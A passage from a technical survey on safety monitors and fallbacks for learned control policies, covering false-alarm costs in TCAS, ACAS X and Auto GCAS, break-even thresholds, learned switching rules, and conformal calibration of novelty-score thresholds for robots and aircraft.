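Falling back can also create danger. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) measured this for the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The study simulated each encounter with and without TCAS, using the same random numbers, to find out which alerts were necessary. TCAS cut the risk of a near collision to 5.5% of its original level. Nearly half of the remaining risk came from encounters in which the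 aircraft would have passed each other safely without an alert.

A needless request for help also costs the operator time, including the time lost in switching attention.

Finally, people may start to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong (the cry-wolf effect) or switch it off. In the same simulations, TCAS issued alerts in 51.1% of close encounters, but only about 0.3% would have ended in a near collision without it, so about one alert in 170 was necessary. A pilot who judged TCAS by this record alone might be slow to obey it.

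The trust lost with each false alarm is harder to estimate. The warning from Mittag and colleagues, mentioned earlier, does not come from experiments with operators. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable*, report that the designers of ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, used an indirect measure. They counted alerts that pilots find surprising, such as an instruction to climb that changes to one to descend. These counts reflect the designers' concerns, but they do not measure how often pilots ignore an alert.

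### The break-even probability

Suppose an agent has to decide once whether to fall back, and the probability of trouble if it continues is p. Three losses matter:

- **D** is the loss if the agent continues into real trouble.
- **d** is the smaller loss if trouble is coming and the agent falls back in time.
- **F** is the cost of falling back when there was no trouble.

Continuing costs pD on average, and falling back costs pd + (1 − p)F. Falling back is therefore cheaper when

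p > F / (F + D − d)

Suppose D = 1,000 and d = 50. If the fallback is a brief pause with F = 10, the agent should pause whenever the probability of trouble exceeds about 1%. If the fallback ends the mission and F = 200, the threshold rises to about 17%.

The break-even probability is higher when the fallback prevents less harm. On ice, braking might reduce the loss only from 1,000 to 900, which would raise the break-even probability to 9% for the brief pause and 67% for the abandoned mission.

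The same method can choose between several fallbacks. Suppose that pausing results in a loss of 10 if there is no trouble and 300 if there is, while abandoning the mission results in a loss of 200 if there is no trouble and 50 if there is. To minimize expected loss, the agent needs two thresholds, so that it continues while the probability of trouble is below 1.4%, pauses between 1.4% and 43%, and abandons the mission above 43%.

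### From a novelty score to a probability

The formula uses a probability of trouble, but most monitors produce a novelty score. Engineers can convert the score into a probability by checking how often the policy failed soon after each score level in recorded or simulated runs. They also have to allow for how rare trouble is.

Suppose trouble begins at one step in 10,000. A novelty score then justifies a brief pause only if it is at least 105 times as common just before trouble as in safe operation, and it justifies abandoning the mission only if it is at least about 2,100 times as common.

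In tests by Mittag and colleagues, the best of fifteen detectors raised alarms on 12.8% of normal steps when its threshold was low enough to catch 95% of abnormal ones. An alarm was therefore about seven times as likely on an abnormal step as on a normal one. If one step in 10,000 were abnormal, the probability that a given alarm was correct would be less than 0.1%, too low to justify even a brief pause. A higher threshold would make each alarm more likely to be correct, but the detector would miss more abnormal steps.

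The 95th-percentile threshold that Mittag and colleagues used for most detectors allows a fair comparison, but it doesn't reflect the consequences of a false alarm or a missed detection. It would be the same for a robot that responds by pausing as for a drone that responds by deploying a parachute.

### Small error rates over many steps

Because false alarms accumulate over a run, even a rate well below the usual 5% per step can be too high. With a false alarm rate of 1% per step, the chance of at least one false alarm in 500 independent steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. Keeping that chance to 5% per run requires a rate of about 0.01% per step.

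At a false alarm rate of 1% per step, a run of 500 steps has five false alarms on average. If each causes a pause with a loss of 10, the total loss is 50 per run. If the policy fails in one run out of 100 with a loss of 1,000, the average loss from failures is only 10 per run. The agent would therefore do better without this monitor.

Correlation between steps can change that conclusion. Suppose the score stays the same for 20 steps at a time, so a run contains 25 independent decisions. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 22%, although 1% of steps still raise one. If each cluster of alarms causes a single pause, the average loss from false alarms is 2.5 per run, and the monitor may be worth having.

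With a threshold that gives a false alarm rate of 0.01% per step, the chance of at least one false alarm in 500 steps would be at most 5%, however the scores were correlated, because it can't exceed the sum of the chances at each step. But this threshold might be much stricter than necessary. With the 20-step clusters, a rate of about 0.2% per step would be enough.

Engineers can avoid having to estimate the correlation by treating each run as a whole. They record the highest score in each normal run, then set the threshold so that only 5% of those maximum scores exceed it. (Conformal calibration can turn this kind of threshold into a guaranteed error rate.)

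One detector that Mittag and colleagues tested applied a whole-run threshold to a score that accumulated over time. It was in alarm on 4.2% of normal steps, only slightly below the usual 5%. Probably a few runs were in alarm most of the time and the rest had no alarms. The detector took 132 steps on average to detect a fault, compared with 46 for a version with an ordinary threshold and no accumulation. Some of the extra delay comes from the accumulation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stricter threshold.

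### When it pays to wait

The break-even formula assumes the agent must decide now. In practice, the agent can often wait for another observation, which may resolve the uncertainty but leaves less time to act.

Suppose the delivery robot detects an unfamiliar shape that has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the losses are the same as for the brief pause above. The average loss is 14 if the robot pauses now and 100 if it continues without any further check. In one second, the robot will be close enough to determine for certain whether the shape is dangerous. If pausing then would still limit the loss from a dangerous shape to 60, the average loss from waiting is only 6. If it would be too late to help, the average loss is 100. The robot should therefore wait only if a later pause would keep the loss from a dangerous shape below 140.

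Under a fixed threshold of 1%, the robot would pause immediately in either case. Kochenderfer and colleagues give a more extreme example with aircraft. An alert now might not prevent a collision, an alert at the next step certainly would, and without an alert a collision is certain. The best rule is to wait one step, but a rule based only on the present probability of collision would alert now and risk a collision.

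Waiting can also make an alarm pointless. Kochenderfer and colleagues assumed that pilots take five seconds to respond to an alert. Their optimised rule gave no alert when two aircraft were at nearly the same height and only a few seconds apart, because the pilot could no longer change the outcome. If there were some chance that the pilot would respond immediately, an alert might be worthwhile even then.

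### How ACAS X puts a price on alerts

Kochenderfer and colleagues took an early step towards ACAS X. Engineers had written the rules of TCAS by hand over several decades, and changing one rule could have unexpected effects on others. Kochenderfer and colleagues instead specified what the system should achieve and let a computer work out when to issue an alert. ACAS X advises human pilots and does not learn in flight, but its designers use dynamic programming, a planning method closely related to reinforcement learning.

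For each encounter, the cost is

conflict + λ × alert

where "conflict" is 1 if the aircraft nearly collide and 0 if they do not, and "alert" is 1 if the pilot receives an alert and 0 otherwise. The designer chooses λ. With λ = 0.1, one near collision counts as much as ten alerts. For a single decision about an alert that would certainly work, the break-even probability is simply λ.

The computer then works backwards in time:

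1. It describes an encounter by the difference in altitude, the time until the aircraft are closest, the vertical speed of each, and any alert already given. A grid of these values has 2.14 million states.
2. At the moment of closest approach, it gives a cost of 1 to states in which the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically, and 0 to the others.
3. It moves back one second. For each state, it considers an alert to climb, an alert to descend, or no alert. It averages the future cost over the states that might follow, and adds λ if the action starts an alert.
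4. It stores the cheapest action and its cost, then moves back another second.

In symbols, the lowest expected cost from state s is

J(s) = minₐ [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)]

Here c is the immediate cost of action a, and P is the probability that state s′ comes next. The future cost includes the option of an alert later, so the calculation accounts for the value of waiting. It takes only seconds on a desktop computer.

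Repeating this for different values of λ produces an operating curve, which shows the level of safety achievable at each alert rate. In a simplified simulation, about 80% of encounters ended safely with no alerts. At low values of λ, up to 99% ended safely, but most encounters then involved an alert. When Kochenderfer and colleagues made the aircraft's movements less predictable, the trade-off between safety and alerts got worse along the whole curve. Better predictions can therefore improve safety without adding alerts, which changing λ can't do.

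Kochenderfer and colleagues prove that no rule can have fewer conflicts than an exact solution at the same alert rate. But a solution calculated on a grid is only approximate. In the most predictable simulation, the optimised rule never got the conflict rate below 0.6%, whereas three simpler rules with fixed probability thresholds reached zero by issuing more alerts. A fixed threshold may therefore work well enough in practice even though it is not optimal in theory.

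They also ran a more realistic test, with 500,000 encounters from a model built on nine months of American radar data. The last row of this table is calculated from their results:

| | No system | TCAS | Optimised logic, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with an alert | 0% | 51.1% | 13.1% |
| Near collisions per 100,000 encounters | 311 | 17 | 42 |
| Alerts per near collision prevented | – | 174 | 49 |

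The optimised logic issued far fewer alerts than TCAS but allowed about two and a half times as many near collisions. For every 100,000 encounters, TCAS issued 38,000 more alerts and prevented 25 more near collisions, which is about 1,500 extra alerts for each additional near collision prevented. TCAS is therefore the better choice if a near collision is worse than 1,500 alerts, which seems likely when hundreds of passengers may be on board.

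The value of 0.1 for λ was arbitrary, and it penalised alerts heavily. With that value, even the optimised logic did worse than having no system, with a cost of about 0.013 per encounter compared with 0.003. Optimising a threshold does not help much if the probabilities behind it are wrong. Here they were wrong because the model covered only vertical movement and assumed that the aircraft would always meet horizontally. Most real aircraft pass to one side of each other, so the logic overestimated the danger and issued more alerts than that value of λ justified.

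### Some alerts cost more than others

Holland and colleagues report on a later version of ACAS X, which engineers had tuned for fifteen months. In simulation, its collision risk was 59% lower than that of TCAS, and it issued at least 50% fewer alerts (the paper gives both 50% and 59% for the reduction in alerts). Disruptive alerts, which require a pilot to start climbing or descending, fell by 28%.

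The first three versions of ACAS X used a single penalty for all alerts, and they issued fewer alerts than TCAS overall but more disruptive ones. The engineers then raised the general penalty and added another that depended on how much the pilot would have to change the aircraft's vertical speed. The system replaced many instructions to climb or descend with milder ones, such as levelling off. The engineers also added a penalty for reversing an instruction, and ACAS X issued less than half as many reversals as TCAS.

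The engineers tuned the system partly on more than 100,000 real encounters that had set off TCAS near busy American airports. Over 80% of TCAS alerts happened during normal operations. Half occurred when pilots were deliberately passing 500 feet above or below another aircraft they could see. These situations were familiar and usually safe, so a general model of aircraft movement estimated their danger poorly. Designers of other monitors could look for similar clusters in their false alarms before raising the threshold for every situation.

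### Why Auto GCAS puts rescue last

The trade-off between false alarms and missed alarms is different for the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over from an F-16's pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

According to Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, the system has three requirements, in order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** It must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put them in danger.
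2. **Do not interfere.** It must let the pilot fly low, attack ground targets, fight other aircraft and fly in close formation.
3. **Prevent collisions.** It must automatically steer the aircraft away from the ground.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011) confirms that avoiding nuisance warnings ranks above recovering the aircraft. Fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose, so a sensitive system would interrupt them frequently. A sudden climb could spoil an attack or endanger another aircraft in the formation.

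Pilots might also switch off a system that often interfered. Suppose one version prevents 98% of crashes into the ground, and pilots always leave it on. A more sensitive version prevents all of these crashes when it is on, but pilots switch it off on one flight in 20. If crashes would otherwise be equally likely on all flights, the second version prevents only 95% of them.

A faster fallback can reduce false alarms even if the detector stays the same. Auto GCAS, for example, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain and first warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright and climbs at 5 g. TCAS has to allow several seconds for a pilot to respond, but Auto GCAS can start its manoeuvre immediately, so it can wait longer before acting. By then, a pilot in a deliberate dive will usually have pulled up, so Auto GCAS can avoid many false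 alarms.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The cockpit gave spoken warnings and the instructor called over the radio three times, but the student could not respond, so warnings alone would not have saved him. Auto GCAS then levelled the wings and pulled up, completing the recovery less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

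The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated web page, credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. According to Shapiro, testers recorded 1,670 automatic climbs without a failure before the system entered service. These figures are strong evidence that the fallback works, but they don't include the number of needless climbs in service, so they can't show how well the system meets its second requirement.

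### Learning when to switch

Dynamic programming becomes impractical when a system has too many variables for a grid. Reinforcement learning in a simulator can find a switching rule instead.

*Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) used reinforcement learning to train a rule for when a simulated six-rotor drone should switch to a fallback. Only this rule was learned, and a conventional autopilot flew the drone. The drone had to follow a planned route without leaving a box-shaped region of airspace, but in random winds it left the region on about a quarter of flights. The fallback turned off the rotors and opened a parachute, which ended the mission.

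Leaving the region carried a penalty of 1, and opening the parachute carried a penalty of α. A higher α therefore discouraged needless parachute landings but reduced safety, much as λ does for alerts. The simulator had more than 250 variables, but the rule used only the distances to the edges of the region, the drone's velocity, the wind, and whether the parachute was already open. It combined these in a weighted sum, which is easier to verify than a neural network.

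Training initially failed because small chances compound over many steps, as they do with false alarms. Reinforcement learning usually tries random actions to discover their effects. A flight lasts hundreds or thousands of steps, so even a small chance of opening the parachute at each step meant that it almost always opened. Training flights rarely completed the mission, so the rule learned to open the parachute on every flight. Lazarus and colleagues solved this by starting training with flights in which a simple rule opened the parachute whenever the drone came within a fixed distance of the edge.

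The learned rule then consistently outperformed the fixed-distance rule across different settings of α and the distance. This makes sense because a drone flying parallel to the edge is in less danger than one flying towards it at the same distance. However, the test covered only one simple mission and used a basic parachute model.

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, treated safety as a strict requirement. Their switching rule earned a reward for each step on which it left an untrusted controller in charge, and a large penalty if the system became unsafe. They calculated how large the penalty had to be:

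r / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

Here r is the highest reward for one step, n is the number of possible states, and γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Any rule can earn at most r / (1 − γ) in total. The penalty outweighs this total even after discounting, so if a safe rule exists, the best rule under these rewards must be safe.

In the experiments, the researchers replaced n with the maximum number of steps in a run. With 400 steps and γ = 0.995, the penalty for becoming unsafe is nearly 1,500 times the reward for one step, so in effect they set D very high relative to F.

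The proof covers the best possible rule, but training a neural network may not produce it. Miller and colleagues therefore tested their trained rules in 100 random trials for each of five simulated tasks, in which vehicles had to follow a leader without hitting it. They compared the rules with a reachability check similar to the one used on the model racing car described earlier. Neither the untrusted controllers nor the backups used reinforcement learning.

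| Task | Time under untrusted controller, learned rule | Time under untrusted controller, comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 65% | 20% |
| Vehicle moving in two dimensions | 57% | 7% |
| The same, with an obstacle | 53% | 78% |
| Aircraft among obstacles | 89% | 48% |
| Group of four vehicles | 47% | 54% |

No trial with either method broke the safety rules. The learned rule left the untrusted controller in charge for longer than the reachability calculation did in three tasks and for less time in the other two, so training had not found the best rule for those two. The learned rule was also faster, taking about 6 milliseconds per decision for the group of four vehicles, compared with 876 for the reachability calculation.

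Zero failures in 100 trials is encouraging but still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, which would be far too high for a vehicle that makes thousands of trips.

The learned rule can give the untrusted controller more freedom partly because it learns how that controller behaves. Miller and colleagues describe a state from which the backup would crash but the untrusted controller would return to safety. An ordinary Simplex system would never enter that state, but the best learned rule may allow it, on the assumption that the untrusted controller will act as it did in training.

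That assumption is risky when the untrusted controller is a learned policy, because novelty may change its behaviour. Retraining the policy could also make the switching rule outdated. Engineers would then lose an advantage of Simplex and have to retest the policy and the rule together after every change.

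## How far can conformal calibration guarantee a false-alarm rate?

Conformal calibration uses recorded runs to set an alarm threshold for a false-alarm rate that designers choose. If new runs resemble the recorded ones, the average false-alarm rate stays at or below the chosen rate, whatever the novelty score measures and however its values are distributed.

### Ranking the next run

The simplest version, split conformal calibration, uses runs that played no part in training the policy or the monitor. To keep the false alarm rate per run below a limit α, engineers take four steps:

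1. They record n successful runs without letting the monitor interrupt them.
2. They note the highest score in each run.
3. They sort these n scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
4. During operation, the monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds this threshold.

With 100 runs and α = 0.05, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 95.95, so the threshold is the 96th lowest score, or the fifth highest.

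The proof assumes that the next successful run is exchangeable with the 100 recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the 101 runs is equally likely. The next run's highest score is therefore equally likely to take any of the 101 positions in a combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it is one of the top five, which has a probability of 5/101, or 4.95%. Ties can only lower this probability. The proof doesn't depend on how the policy learned, so it applies to both reinforcement learning and imitation.

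A lower false-alarm limit requires more calibration runs. For α = 0.05 the minimum is 19, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list of calibration scores. Ten runs can't support any limit below 1/11, or 9.1%. Römer and colleagues, whose monitor combines a novelty score with the policy's uncertainty about its actions, had only ten calibration runs for each of their two real-world tasks. They averaged their results over ten limits from 1% to 10%, but ten runs could support only the 10% limit.

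The 4.95% is also an average over all the sets of 100 runs the engineers might have recorded. They have only one set, and if its scores happen to be low, the threshold will be too low for every later run. If the runs are independent, about two-thirds of possible sets give a true false alarm rate between 3% and 7%, and about one in six gives a rate above 7%. With 1,000 runs, the typical error shrinks from about two percentage points to 0.7. Engineers who want to be 95% sure that their own threshold keeps the rate below 5% can use the second-highest of 100 scores instead of the fifth-highest, but the monitor will miss more failures.

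The limit applies to each run, so the number of false alarms in a day depends on how long a run lasts. If a delivery robot's calibration runs last ten minutes and it works eight hours a day, it completes 48 runs a day. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per run, it averages 2.4 false alarms a day.

### Thresholds that change during a run

Calibration uses only the highest score from each run, so the steps within a run can depend on one another in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable.

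A single threshold for the whole run must be high enough for the most variable part of an ordinary run, so it can miss unusual scores in other parts. Suppose a robot arm's novelty score averages 2 while reaching for a cup and 7 while grasping it. A constant threshold might have to be 9, so a score of 5 during the reach would raise no alarm even though it would be very unusual.

Engineers could instead calculate a separate 95th percentile for each step, but this doesn't limit the false-alarm rate for the whole run, as Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReAP*, their paper on a monitor for robot policies trained by imitation.

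A functional conformal band gives a threshold that varies with time and still covers the whole run. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, built one for a similar monitor as follows:

1. They divide the successful calibration runs into two groups, with 30% in group A and 70% in group B.
2. From group A, they calculate the average score μ(t) at each time t and a typical spread σ(t) around it.
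3. For each run in group B, they find the largest value of (score − μ(t)) / σ(t). This is the run's most unusual moment, relative to what is normal at that time.
4. They take a high percentile of these values, such as the 95th, and call it h.
5. The threshold at time t is μ(t) + hσ(t).

Each run in group B again contributes one number, so the ranking argument still works if h is the number at the position given by the earlier formula. For the robot arm, suppose the spread is 0.5 during the reach and 1 during the grasp, and h is 2. The threshold is then 3 during the reach and 9 during the grasp, so a score of 5 during the reach raises an alarm.

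In this case, the band leaves only 70 of the 100 runs for setting the threshold. It also assumes that successful runs follow a similar timetable. Römer and colleagues point out that a robot that grasps an object only on its second attempt will produce high scores later than usual, possibly after the threshold has fallen.

Liu and colleagues reduce this problem by measuring time as a fraction of the run completed. The length of a run is unknown until it ends, so during operation their monitor uses the average length of the successful calibration runs. This performed best of the six kinds of threshold they compared, but it weakens the theoretical guarantee because calibration runs use their own lengths while a new run uses the average, so the two are no longer strictly exchangeable. They treat the limit as a target and check the false alarm rate on separate test runs.

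### Promised and measured rates

When test conditions match calibration conditions, measured false-alarm rates are usually close to the target. The monitor in *ReAP* combines a detector, which evaluates the current camera image, with a predictor, which evaluates where the proposed action will lead. It raises an alarm if either part does. If each part kept its false-alarm rate below 15%, the combined rate would be below 30%, regardless of how the two parts' false alarms were correlated.

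In one set of tests with OpenVLA, a policy that turns images and instructions into robot movements, the detector raised alarms in 14 of 75 successful runs and the predictor in 13. Both rates are slightly above 15%, which could easily be chance. Together they raised alarms in 21 runs, or 28%. With another policy, π0, they raised alarms in only 3 of 90 successful runs, which is well within the limit but suggests that the thresholds could have been lower.

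Designers who want a combined false-alarm limit of 15% could give each part a limit of 7.5%. They could also calibrate the two parts as one monitor by taking the larger of the two standardised scores at each step. The second method would usually bring the actual rate closer to 15%, since the parts often raise alarms in the same runs.

Results can be very different in unfamiliar conditions. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) set thresholds for several kinds of score at the 95th percentile of successful familiar runs. In one task, two simulated robots used a policy trained by imitation to close a box. They succeeded in 91% of familiar runs, but only 41% when the researchers changed the box's size and proportions.

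One score measured whether successive action plans agreed. It raised alarms in 6% of successful familiar runs and 7% of successful unfamiliar ones. Three others measured how far the camera images differed from those in the calibration runs. They raised alarms in 2% to 5% of successful familiar runs but in every successful unfamiliar one. These three scores correctly detected that the boxes in the unfamiliar runs were new, but the policy could close those boxes without help.

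| Monitor | Test conditions | Target limit | Successful runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, OpenVLA | Familiar | 30% | 28% |
| Liu and colleagues, π0 | Familiar | 30% | 3% |
| Agia and colleagues, action agreement | Familiar | 5% | 6% |
| Agia and colleagues, action agreement | Unfamiliar | 5% | 7% |
| Agia and colleagues, image novelty | Familiar | 5% | 2–5% |
| Agia and colleagues, image novelty | Unfamiliar | 5% | 100% |
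| Römer and colleagues, constant threshold | Mostly unfamiliar | 1–10% | 13% |
| Römer and colleagues, conformal band | Mostly unfamiliar | 1–10% | 16% |

The false-alarm rate of Römer and colleagues' monitor also exceeded its target, which averaged 5.5%. They attribute this mainly to the deliberately changed conditions in about 70% of their test runs. They also used the same successful runs to train the novelty detector and to set its threshold, so those runs looked more familiar to the detector than new successful runs will. Setting the threshold on separate runs would remove that error.

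In failed runs, the two thresholds with a guarantee also raised their first alarm later, on average 45% to 47% of the way through the time allowed for the task. The average was 30% for the simpler time-varying threshold described earlier, which has no guarantee. The conformal band caught 72% of failures, more than the constant threshold but fewer than the simpler time-varying threshold.

Park and colleagues tested their monitor on tasks that appeared in neither its training nor its calibration data, and they acknowledge that exchangeability holds only approximately for these tasks. Balanced accuracy barely changed for OpenVLA (85% on known tasks and 83% on new ones) or π0 (89% on both). For a third policy on a different set of tasks, it fell from 86% to 71%. Balanced accuracy can fall because of more false alarms, more misses or both, so these results are only indirect evidence about the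 false alarm rate.

None of these experiments used a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The ranking argument applies to such a policy as long as it stays fixed. If the policy keeps learning during operation, its runs gradually change, and engineers have to recalibrate the monitor.

### Why a limit on misses needs recorded failures

A low false alarm rate does not imply that a monitor detects anything. Suppose a faulty monitor picks a random number at the start of each run and uses it as the score throughout. Conformal calibration would still hold its false alarm rate to 5%, but the monitor would also catch only 5% of failures.

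Real scores can have a milder form of this problem. On the box-closing task with unfamiliar boxes, the action-agreement score caught 99% of failures, most of which involved erratic movements. In other tests, where the policy mostly failed by confidently doing the wrong thing, the score caught 44%. Agia and colleagues note that guaranteeing failure detection would require calibrating on failed runs as well as successful ones.

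This is because the ranking argument covers only the kind of run that engineers have ranked. They can learn from successful runs how high the score goes when all is well, but not how high it will be before a crash. Zhang's grid controller, described earlier, similarly sets its threshold using simulated cases of harm. Recording failures of a physical robot is harder, since each one may damage the robot or injure someone.

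Sinha and colleagues found a way to record failures safely for Fallback-Safe MPC, the controller that always keeps a plan it can follow without its camera. They calibrate on perception faults rather than crashes. A fault occurs when the error in the estimated position or heading exceeds the set bound. It does no harm if the fallback begins at once. Their method has three steps:

1. Engineers record runs in the conditions they expect, using an accurate outside measurement of the machine's true state. This measurement acts as a perfect monitor and starts the fallback at the first fault.
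2. For each run with a fault, they note the novelty score at the moment of the first fault. They ignore the other runs.
3. During operation, the monitor compares each new score with this list. It raises an alarm unless nearly all the recorded fault scores are higher. The chosen risk δ determines what counts as "nearly all".

Each run contributes at most one score, so the method again avoids the problem of correlated steps. One score is enough because only the first fault matters. If the monitor raises an alarm at or before that fault, the stored plan is still valid.

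Sinha and colleagues prove that the probability of a miss, given that a fault occurs, is at most

δ + 1/(N + 1) + TV

Here N is the number of recorded faults. TV is the total variation distance, which measures how much the distribution of situations at the first fault differs between calibration and operation. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap.

If TV is 0 and engineers want a total limit of 5%, they need more than 19 recorded faults. With exactly 19, 1/(N + 1) is already 5%, so δ would have to be 0 and the monitor would have to raise an alarm at every step. With 99 faults, 1/(N + 1) is 1%, so they can set δ to 4%. The total is also a limit on the probability that the machine breaks its safety rules, provided the controller's other assumptions hold.

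The method adapts an algorithm from *Sample-efficient safety assurances using conformal prediction*, by Luo, Zhao, Kuck and colleagues. That algorithm covers a single prediction, and Sinha and colleagues extended it to a monitor that checks repeatedly during a run.

They tested it on the simulated taxiing aircraft, using the reconstruction error of the camera images as the score. They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 others with the same mix of clear and bad weather. The measured miss rate stayed within the theoretical limit for every value of δ. The false alarm rate was close to zero even when the limit on misses was as low as 5%.

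That rate counts only runs in which the fallback began without any perception fault. It excludes most of the needless stops mentioned earlier, probably because the camera's estimates in those runs were wrong but would not have led to an accident.

The theorem limits the miss rate, but the false-alarm rate depends on the quality of the score. With a poor score, limiting misses would require such a low threshold that the fallback would start constantly. Engineers who have recorded both successful runs and faults can check whether a score is good enough by calculating two thresholds. Suppose keeping false alarms below 5% requires a threshold of at least 7, and keeping misses below 5% requires one of at most 9. Any threshold between 7 and 9 then meets both limits. If the limit on misses instead required a threshold of at most 5, no threshold would meet both, and the engineers would need a better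 score or a looser limit.

### When operation differs from calibration

The false-alarm guarantee depends on exchangeability, which requires new runs to resemble the recorded ones. Engineers install a novelty monitor because some runs won't, so a critic could fairly object that the guarantee fails under the conditions the monitor is meant to detect.

Calibration conditions don't have to match training conditions. Sinha and colleagues suggest using their method when an aircraft whose perception network was trained on images of American runways moves to Europe. A few supervised trials at European airports would give the monitor a guarantee for those airports. The taxiing test also calibrated under new conditions: the network had trained only on clear mornings, and the calibration runs included rain, snow and darkness. Conformal calibration can therefore cover novelty that engineers expect and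 can reproduce.

The limit on false alarms in familiar conditions also holds despite the objection, because it concerns ordinary successful runs, and those still happen after the agent has met something strange. This guarantee is useful because most robots spend most of their time in ordinary conditions.

Detection of unexpected novelty has no such protection. If a stone cracks the aircraft's camera lens, the calibration runs contain nothing similar, and the score might rise or stay the same. TV in the formula could then be close to 1, making the limit meaningless. Sinha and colleagues note that nobody can calculate a tight limit on TV without further assumptions, so engineers can't tell from the formula how much of the guarantee remains.

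Even for known conditions, the guarantee is an average over the mix of conditions in the calibration data. Suppose 90% of the recorded faults came from rain and 10% from snow. A monitor that caught every rain fault and missed half the snow faults would meet a guaranteed miss rate of 5%. At an airport where all the faults came from snow, it would miss half of them. Engineers can avoid this by calibrating separately for each kind of weather, but they then need at least 20 recorded faults for each kind.

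Gradual changes can also invalidate the false-alarm limit. Suppose the highest score in each ordinary run follows a normal distribution and the threshold is at the 95th percentile. If an ageing camera raises all the scores by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate increases from 5% to 26%, and if it raises them by two, the rate reaches 64%. A shift in the other direction causes fewer alarms, which is harder to notice and may be more dangerous, because the scores before a failure may have fallen too.

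Engineers can watch for an increase in the alarm rate by counting alarms. If the true rate is 5%, the chance of six or more alarms in 20 independent runs is about 1 in 3,000, so that many alarms would be strong evidence that something has changed. Engineers can't tell from the count whether the policy is now failing or only the scores have drifted.

### When the fallback changes the runs

The fallback can make later runs differ from the calibration runs. It doesn't affect the probability of the first alarm, since the run was normal until then. But after a stop in an unusual place, the learned policy would resume from states that may not appear in any calibration run, so the limit doesn't cover a second alarm. Sinha and colleagues analyze runs only until the fallback begins.

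Some fallbacks also act before any alarm. Fallback-Safe MPC slows a drone to keep a landing site within reach, and a slower robot sees its surroundings change less at each step. Sinha and colleagues therefore record their calibration runs with the same controller that will operate later. If engineers calibrate with the plain policy and add the cautious controller afterwards, the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

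Recalibrating on runs from operation can also raise the false alarm rate, because the monitor interrupts the runs with the highest scores and so keeps them out of the new calibration set. Suppose the threshold is at the 95th percentile and engineers reset it using only the successful runs that finished without an alarm. The new threshold is at the 95th percentile of the lowest 95% of scores, so the false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 9.8%. After five such updates it is about 26%, even though the robot and its surroundings haven't changed. To prevent this, engineers can let a random sample of runs continue under close supervision after an alarm, or replay interrupted runs in a simulator.

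### Can the threshold adapt?

Adaptive conformal methods adjust the threshold during operation instead of assuming that conditions stay the same. In a simple version with a 5% target, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.95 and each run without one lowers it by 0.05. These changes cancel out when there is one false alarm for every 19 other runs, which is a rate of 5%.

Adjusting the threshold after each run gives a guarantee without exchangeability. Suppose all scores lie between 0 and 20. The threshold can't go far above 20, because alarms would stop and it would fall, or far below 0, because every run would raise an alarm and it would rise. It therefore stays within a range of about 21. After 1,000 runs, the share with a false alarm must be within about two percentage points of 5%, however conditions changed. After 100 runs, the same calculation allows an error of 21 points, so the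 guarantee is useful only over many runs.

This method works well for slow drift, such as an ageing camera, but it can do harm when novelty is sudden, because it relies on identifying which alarms were false. Once a fallback has taken over, nobody can observe whether the policy would have coped.

If the software counts every alarm as false, it will gradually raise fewer alarms about a persistent danger. Suppose the threshold is 9 when a robot moves to a foggy harbour, where every run reaches a score of 20. The first 12 runs raise alarms, and each alarm raises the threshold by 0.95, until it passes 20. From then on, only about one foggy run in 20 raises an alarm. The software appears to meet its false-alarm target, but the fog is as thick as before and the policy may be failing in it.

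Using the same method to control misses would be worse, because the threshold would adapt only after failures. A long-run miss rate of 5% might be acceptable for a robot that sometimes drops a block, but not for an aircraft that would have to crash before its threshold was adjusted.

Another approach gives more weight to the calibration runs that most resemble current conditions. If snow caused 10% of the recorded faults but now causes half, those faults can count for more. This requires a good estimate of how the mix of conditions has changed, and it can't weight a condition that was never recorded.

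Sinha and colleagues add that existing methods for relaxing the exchangeability assumption don't apply to the correlated steps within a single run. Designers can still use them between runs, with each run's highest score as one observation. The threshold then stays fixed during a run, so it can't adapt if fog arrives halfway through. A designer could also cap the adaptive threshold so the robot in the harbour would keep raising alarms, but the false alarm rate might then stay above 5% for as long as the fog lasted.

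## When may the learned policy take control again?

An alarm starts the fallback, and a separate rule has to end it. If the rule is too strict, a false alarm can keep the agent in fallback for the rest of the run, and if it is too lenient, the learned policy may lead the agent back into the danger the fallback just avoided.

### Four rules for returning

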